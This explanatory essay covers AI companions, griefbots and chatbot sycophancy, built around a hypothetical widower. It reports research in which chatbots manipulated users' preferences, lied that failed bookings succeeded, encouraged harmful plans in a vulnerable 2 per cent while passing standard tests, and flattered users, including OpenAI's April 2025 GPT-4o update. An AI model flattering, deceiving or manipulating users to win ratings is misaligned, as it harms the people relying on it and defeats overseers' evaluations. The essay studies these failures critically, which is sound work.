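Moreishness is not always bad. The most gripping stories may also be the best ones, so that v equals 2 + 0.8p instead of staying at 2. His benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, and falls after that. A rule against anything gripping would therefore also deprive him of some benefit.

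The model depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self is right about what makes a person better off. A man who means to look through one photograph album and looks through six may decide afterwards that the plan was the mistake. Still, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier, which is hard to explain if scrolling had been doing them good.

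### Wanting without liking

The two-selves model does not explain why an urge to continue would outlast the enjoyment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, of the University of Michigan, has studied that question for decades, mostly in rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers can therefore judge how much a rat likes a food from its facial expressions, and how much it wants the food from what it does to get it.

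Animals can want something without liking it more, and like something without wanting it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, will starve beside a full dish, yet they still lick their lips, a sign of pleasure, when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Electrically stimulating one part of the brain makes rats eat greedily, but their faces show no extra pleasure. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, and that dopamine matters mainly for wanting. He and his colleague Terry Robinson used this to explain addiction. Repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so reminders of the drug set off stronger cravings, even though the drug gives no more pleasure than it used to and often gives less.

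The electrodes that Bostrom's machine implants in people's pleasure centres might not give them much pleasure. Berridge has argued that some of the electrodes that earlier researchers thought were producing pleasure may mostly have produced an urge to keep pressing the button that activated them.

This is also a problem for the children's new objective. The number of times the widower asks for the replica measures how much he wants it. A rating at the end of each conversation, which is closer to what chatbot developers train on, would come nearer to measuring how much he likes it. If he asked more often while enjoying it less, only the rating would reflect the drop in enjoyment, and neither would measure how the rest of his week was going.

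Evidence from rats and drug use may not apply to conversation, though, and people can want something more while enjoying it less for ordinary reasons. For example, a man may keep ringing a friend whose company has become dull because he has lost touch with his other friends.

### When the supply changes the want

The widower's reflective self has stayed the same so far, but months with the replica might change it too. Suppose his daughter's visits start to feel like hard work next to a voice that never contradicts him, and the 4 in his welfare formula falls to 1, as if he had become the man with few friends and no family nearby. Four hours with the replica are better than sixteen under the old formula but worse under the new one. Both calculations are correct. The software, which helped change him, would get opposite instructions from him before and after the change.

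*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to analyse such cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. An AI influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

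Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later showing at +100. If the AI's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and it plans at least three steps ahead, the best policy is to convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change. If the changed person would, on average and in the long run, give higher ratings than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. They think recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising the sum of ratings in this way.

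Making a system plan less far ahead stops it from using tactics that take a long time to work, but it can still use ones that work quickly. Clickbait, for example, gets a click immediately and loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans far enough ahead to account for that loss has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

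An AI that serves a person's earlier self can hold him to wishes he no longer has, even though that self looks safest because nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the children installed the system in the week after the funeral, when their father wanted only to hear his wife's voice. An AI that served him as he was that week would still be acting on that wish years later. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. His AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the AI keeps encouraging him because that is what he originally wanted.

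Serving the later self is worse, because any change the person ends up approving of then counts as a success. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her, and she ends up eating badly but feeling content.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a problem with each. An AI could serve the wants a person would have had without it. For the widower, that might mean letting his grief ease at its own pace, but then the AI would get no credit for helping him recover sooner. If it must not affect how his preferences develop at all, it will often be unable to do anything. It could also serve his reflective preference, what he would choose after informed and unhurried thought, provided someone can determine what that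 is.

Their own answer is the most cautious. The AI may act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would prefer to having no AI, and among those it should choose a policy that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, this rule leaves the AI nothing to do. In the widower's case, it allows some time with the replica. Four hours scores higher than none on both his old and new formulas, and on the old one longer times still do, up to 12.8 hours. The rule would therefore forbid 16 or 20 hours, however much the changed man asked for them, but it would not settle the choice between four and 12.8.

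They suspect there is no definitive answer, and point out that people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without having a theory of it. That seems right, but a friend sees only a few people and has other things to do, while software can try thousands of small influences on millions of users and keep the ones that raise its score.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether AI can separate wanting from liking. The researchers ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults between April and June 2025, using Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They varied how "relationship-seeking" the model was, meaning how much it showed a personality, joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided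 in the user and took an interest in the relationship.

The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activity as it wrote. Written instructions would have been easier for participants to undo by asking the model to talk differently. The researchers multiplied the vector by one of five numbers, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm). A separate study with 297 people confirmed that users noticed the differences in warmth and that the model remained coherent.

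In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose. They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had one session and returned about a month later.

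Most comparisons are between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the warm versions had become a little less engaging and the cold ones a little more. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose over the month with every version, and rose faster the warmer the model was. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm models. People who had used a warm model also rated themselves about 6 points more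 likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. That comparison is randomised, so it is fairly good evidence that supplying this kind of company increases people's stated demand for it.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were closer to the peak than to the point where warmth starts to repel people.

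To see whether wanting and liking diverged in individuals, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in both, using separation distress to measure wanting and the ratings to measure liking. Both rose for 45.2 per cent of people and fell for 18.1 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23.0 per cent came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming.

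That last figure covers everyone in the main trial, including people who spent a month discussing policy with a cold model, so it is not the share of people whom warm chatbots made dependent. Kirk and colleagues express the effect of warmth, which is the difference between the groups, as a number needed to harm. This is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to have the bad outcome. For warm models compared with cold ones it was 23, or about four extra people in every hundred. For warm models with emotional conversations, compared with cold models with political ones, it was 11, or about nine extra people in every hundred. The evidence for the first difference is modest, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 40, while the evidence for the second is much stronger.

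The label "dependency" is also stronger than the measurements can support. Participants were included in the group if one trend rose and the other fell, however slightly. Wanting was measured by a single question about sadness, and most of the rise in the answers came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI. They could have been sorry to lose it without craving it.

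After four weeks, the trial found no difference between warm and cold models in their effect on people's emotional health (a combined score for mood, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small differences. Warm models made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

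Kirk and colleagues recruited their two trials, one lasting a month and the other a single session, separately from the same pool of people, so several of the most striking comparisons were not randomised. At the end of each trial, participants could leave at once or give up some of their time to say goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. People who had discussed policy for a month also had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed their feelings did not. Either result could reflect differences between the people in the two trials. The saddest participants were the most likely to want an AI companion in future, but this is only a correlation. Neither trial had a group that never used the AI, so the lack of benefit from warm models is better evidence about the effect of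 warmth than about the effect of using a chatbot at all.

Kirk and colleagues found that the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to agree with users or flatter them at the cost of the truth. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from users being agreed with, rather than from the model's warmth.

By contrast, the model's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice five days in a row. Here too, how close they felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

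### Why some studies find that companions ease loneliness

Other researchers have found clear benefits. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after a 15-minute activity. Talking to an AI companion lowered the average from 33.5 to 26.8, and talking to another person lowered it by about the same amount, from 38.4 to 31.3. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. In a later experiment, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike one by 2.1. The difference seemed to depend largely on whether people felt heard.

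De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study with daily chats. Loneliness fell during each day's conversation, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. But it also declined over the week in a control group that only answered a few questions each day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily survey may have felt like someone checking in. Just after talking, the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group, though the difference was not statistically clear on every day. The study is good evidence that people feel less lonely right after a conversation, but much weaker evidence that a week of conversations leaves them less lonely in general.

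The largest month-long study of an ordinary chatbot came from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

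The result that worried people most was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people had been at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use could have been a cause of these outcomes or a result of them. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more.

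Fang and colleagues did assign conversation topics at random, and the topics had mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the AI. The results may differ because Fang and colleagues compared personal conversations with ones on topics people chose themselves, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with debates on British policy.

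The studies of loneliness seem to conflict mostly because they asked about it at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people minutes after a conversation, while the month-long trials asked about their lives more generally. The widower could be less lonely at a quarter past nine than at nine every night for a year, and still be as lonely at the end of the year as he was at the start.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues asked 296 first-term university students to either text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only texting another student reduced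 it, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but Li suggests it helped less with loneliness because the students had no chance to look after it in return.

The students also did not get hooked. After the trial, those with a human partner were the most likely to carry on. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes another trial that supports the same conclusion.

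For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. According to the review, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

A chatbot's purpose may matter too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, in a randomised trial at several institutions. Its users' positive feelings, sense of belonging and resilience improved compared with a control group. Talking to software may therefore do lasting good, and the results for general chatbots may partly reflect what their developers built them to do.

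Participants in all of these trials used the AI for far less than the widower's 20 hours a week. Those in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to it for less than an hour a week. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, or a little over three hours a week, a level at which the replica still does the widower good. The trials found little harm, but the 20-hour model would predict the same at these doses, so they cannot show what happens to people who use a companion for much of the day.

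Evidence about committed users is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the service themselves. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The participants reported better wellbeing, fewer symptoms of mental illness and new social skills. They also said that the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit, and that they had become less interested in romance with people. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common this is, but it shows that the same person can report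 both these benefits and these harms.

### Do people's choices change?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI changes whom people turn to next. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

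About 68 per cent of the AI group preferred the AI to begin with, and five minutes of talking to it hardly changed that share. The share preferring an AI changed more among people who talked to a stranger, falling from about 62 per cent. Many of them had expected to feel judged but found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. People in the AI group also came to think better of the AI. Some of the apparent change in what people want may therefore come from learning what each kind of conversation is like, which most of them would presumably welcome.

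Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial, and found that daily use shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how their preferences would have changed without one.

One three-week experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include people without an AI. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, and those given an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel like more work and less rewarding. The same effect on the widower would make him value an afternoon with his daughter less, so by his own changed judgement he would have a better reason to ask for the replica instead.

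## Do today's chatbots learn to give people too much of what they like?

In that three-week experiment, researchers made one AI flattering on purpose. Commercial chatbots can become flattering during training without anyone intending it, because the people who rate their answers often enjoy being agreed with. Sycophancy is therefore a good place to look for over-supply in products people already use. Some agreement does people good, and a man who doubts himself after a bereavement may need more of it than most. The worry is that training keeps making chatbots more agreeable after the extra agreement has stopped helping.

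### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Suppose the widower also uses an ordinary chatbot. He tells it that his daughter has invited him to lunch on Sunday, and asks whether it would be all right to stay at home. The chatbot could reply that he has been through a great deal and should be gentle with himself, or that his daughter has lost her mother and may want him there. It gives the first reply, and he feels relieved and presses the thumbs-up button.

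The company now has the widower's message, the reply and his thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such data can change ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. Thumbs-ups can feed into one of these signals. After many rounds, the model is a little more likely to give the gentle reply to other users.

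He stays at home on Sunday. His daughter eats alone, and over the next year she invites him less often. The company learns none of this, because he pressed the button on Friday, before any of it happened. He could complain later, but only if he connected the missing invitations with a reply that had made him feel better.

OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules, so the effect of thumbs depends on how much weight they get. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's main signal scores the gentle reply at 0.4 and the frank one at 0.6, while the signal based on thumbs scores them at 0.9 and 0.5. If thumbs make up 20 per cent of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.58 to 0.50. If they make up 40 per cent, the gentle reply wins by 0.60 to 0.56. The winner changes when thumbs reach a third of the total. A company could therefore make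 its chatbot more flattering without intending to, just by giving thumbs more weight, even if neither signal got any worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes that were meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

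Before the update's release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. But no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test and user results than to the experts' unease, and released the update.

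The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. Flattery that raised the score in training would raise it in the trial too. The experts at least used a different kind of evidence.

Once the update reached everyone, the new version complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people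 were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations, which are both plausible and compatible. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A fuller account, published a few days later, adds the new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the lack of a test for sycophancy. But it describes its diagnosis as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the new signal is a possible cause, not a proven one. Memory is another possible cause, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

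The company caught this update because its flattery was so crude that people complained. A milder version that people enjoyed could have passed the same checks and stayed in use.

### When ratings are the only signal

Published some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens if a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings and little else. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process with the changed chatbot.

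In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rewarded it for supporting them. It learned to encourage them. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

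Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful plans, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information about their characters, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The background usually hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint. Treating the two groups differently earned the chatbot the best ratings from both.

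Users' ratings are riskier than paid raters' in one respect. A chatbot in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters in general. But a user's messages can reveal what will please that user. A chatbot trained on users' ratings might tell a lonely widower to stay at home and tell his daughter, who asks the same question, to go out and see people, if that is what each wants to hear.

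The researchers then tried to fix the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change even in the worst chatbots, and showed none at all in the one that targeted 2 per cent of users.

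Williams and colleagues used simulated users, designed so that bad advice would get good ratings. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to give bad advice, but no major developer is known to train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce this behaviour. Its most useful result for judging real products is that a good average score on a sycophancy test is very weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a small group of susceptible people.

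### How much more often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of GPT-4o from before the withdrawn update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment on people.

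The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns, and counted how often people and models approved of what the asker had done or planned to do. The preprint's headline was that models approve 50 per cent more than humans, and the journal version puts it at 49 per cent. Both figures refer to percentage points. People approved 39 per cent of the time, and the charts show the models about 48 points higher, at roughly 87 per cent. A rate 50 per cent higher than the human one would have been about 58 per cent. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, makes the same correction and gives the highest rate for any model as 94 per cent.

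Cheng and colleagues based the 87 per cent only on answers that openly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027. They report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. A more careful summary would be that these chatbots often avoided taking sides, but usually sided with the user when they did take one.

Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because users had judged that the poster was. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

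That example is hard to defend, but the 51 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to give a bare verdict in this test, and a coin toss would also have favoured half the posters. The figure shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not whether the reason was flattery or poor judgement. The comparison with human advice is better evidence of a bias towards the user, and so is a third test, in which the models were given 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They approved in 47 per cent of the answers that took a side.

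Cheng and colleagues then studied how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real dispute from their own past with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table gives the average rating after a supportive reply minus the average after a critical one.

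| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to mend things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how friendly the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The preprint covers the first and last rows, which together include its 1,604 participants. The effects were roughly a third to two-thirds smaller when people talked about their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Neither a friendlier tone nor the label saying who wrote the reply changed how far people were swayed, although they trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

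People also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live conversations, they were 13 per cent more willing to use the flattering AI again, and some described it as objective or fair. Training a chatbot on these ratings would train it to flatter.

It is less clear whether the flattery harmed them. There was no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the gaps in the table combine the effects of flattery and criticism. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was to blame. The critical AI found fault with everyone, including any participants who had behaved well, some of whom would have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured people's intentions only minutes later and did not follow up to see who made peace.

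Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports a later experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in October 2026, that provides part of the missing comparison. In it, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The results for the ordinary model were close to those for the validating one on all these measures, which suggests that people who don't change any settings get something close to the flattering version.

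### What people rate highly in real conversations

Experiments like these last a few minutes and use problems that researchers have chosen or screened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, over one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and classify the conversations. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or did the work there.

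The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. You can seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so the classifiers mostly rated the potential for each of these, from none to severe. If an AI confirmed to a user that the government was plotting against them, that would count as severe distortion of beliefs. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of human judgements, which is a fairly forgiving standard on a four-level scale.

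Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, Sharma and colleagues calculate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have around 76,000 of these. Mild cases were far more frequent, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds, according to Anthropic's own summary. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

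When an AI seemed to encourage false beliefs, it most commonly did so by agreeing with something the user already suspected, often about what another person was thinking. It seldom invented anything. People also asked whether they were wrong, what they should do, or exactly what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. Claude mostly gave them what they asked for, as the widower's software does.

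To see how people felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table shows these ratings alongside the rate of severe cases in the main sample.

| What the AI might distort | Severe cases | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it had happened |
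|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Signs of distorted action typically came from people who had sent a message Claude wrote for them, usually to a partner or relative, and came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Unlike the Friday-night thumbs-up, their ratings seem to reflect what happened afterwards. The ratings were low, but this is unsurprising because the classifier often identified these cases by the person's regret. It could detect regret only if it appeared in the same conversation, so someone who regretted a message a month later and never reopened the chat would count as satisfied.

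The top row is more worrying. People who had taken on a false belief still rated the conversation well, even though some had ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it. Asking them later would not necessarily help, since most of them went on believing it.

This doesn't prove that people liked these conversations because of the disempowerment. Someone who asks for a complete message to send and gets one may be pleased simply because the chatbot did what they asked. The researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The definition is also debatable. Answering directly when a user hands over a value judgement can count as supporting disempowerment, but tired people sometimes want to be told what to do and aren't harmed by it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect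 a lasting human wish to defer to others.

Developers normally train chatbots with a reward model, which this paper calls a preference model, rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would seem to reward disempowerment. The researchers therefore also tested training more directly, using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had an AI write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model then picked the answer it scored highest from larger and larger selections of them.

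If that model shared the preference in the thumbs data, the share of disempowering answers should have risen as it had more answers to choose from, and if it disfavoured them, the share should have fallen. The share changed little. The researchers also simulated a preference model that always avoided disempowering answers when it could, which showed that better answers were often available. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that graded the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. Still, this is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, because on this test Anthropic's training signal did not push the chatbot towards disempowering answers, though it did little to push it away from them.

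### The picture in late 2026

Developers have changed their methods since the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and would be willing to hold a model back over its personality. That October, in an addition to GPT-5's system card (the safety report published with the model), it introduced a test for emotional reliance and used it to compare the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that sycophancy had been declining from one generation of its models to the next. Companies also train chatbots partly on material generated from written principles, which doesn't depend on what users enjoyed, although Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central part.

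It is hard to tell from outside how much these changes have achieved. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and their successors may behave better. Hall and Hart's more recent experiment found an ordinary chatbot still close to the flattering one. Lee also reports a simulation from Georgia Tech, publicised in October 2026, in which a single instruction not to just agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent. This is encouraging because it means the models can behave differently, but it also means that much of their agreement with delusions was avoidable.

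OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having another AI check whether ChatGPT's output breaks the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. A chatbot could pass this test every evening of the widower's year, with kind and sensible replies, while he gradually stopped calling anyone else. The trials by Kirk and colleagues found that attachment built up over weeks in much this way. More generally, a model that passes tests may still fail in other settings, as the chatbot that learned to target 2 per cent of simulated users illustrates. In September 2026 OpenAI amended the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

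Anthropic's feedback data seem to conflict with its report of declining sycophancy. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Both findings can be true. As chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, people have less reason to send feedback about them, so personal conversations may make up a larger share of those rated. People may also have become more willing to confide in chatbots. Anthropic says it cannot separate these explanations, and the timing does not show that any particular model caused the increase.

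The best reason for calm is that severe cases are rare. That is reassuring about delusions and ruined relationships, but less so about over-supply, which need not look severe in any single conversation. The gentle reply about Sunday lunch would probably count as mild or not at all, and it might even have been good advice that week, but getting the same answer every week would be a problem.

The evidence so far suggests that chatbots have learned to agree with people more than other people do, and that people tend to like it. Researchers don't yet know whether people get so much agreement that it makes their lives worse. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, but finding out would require following the same people for months, including their lives away from the screen. Chatbot companies hold most of the records that such a study would start from. Anthropic has run a pilot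 in which three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of how people use Claude, and it hopes to expand the programme.

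## What happens when the comfort is a copy of someone who has died?

A griefbot is an AI system that imitates a particular dead person in conversation, like the replica in the widower's house. Researchers also call these systems deadbots or generative ghosts. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people took weeks to grow attached to an ordinary chatbot, but someone who uses a griefbot may already have been attached to the person it imitates for forty years. That existing attachment could make a griefbot unusually comforting and also unusually hard to give up.

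### How people make and sell griefbots

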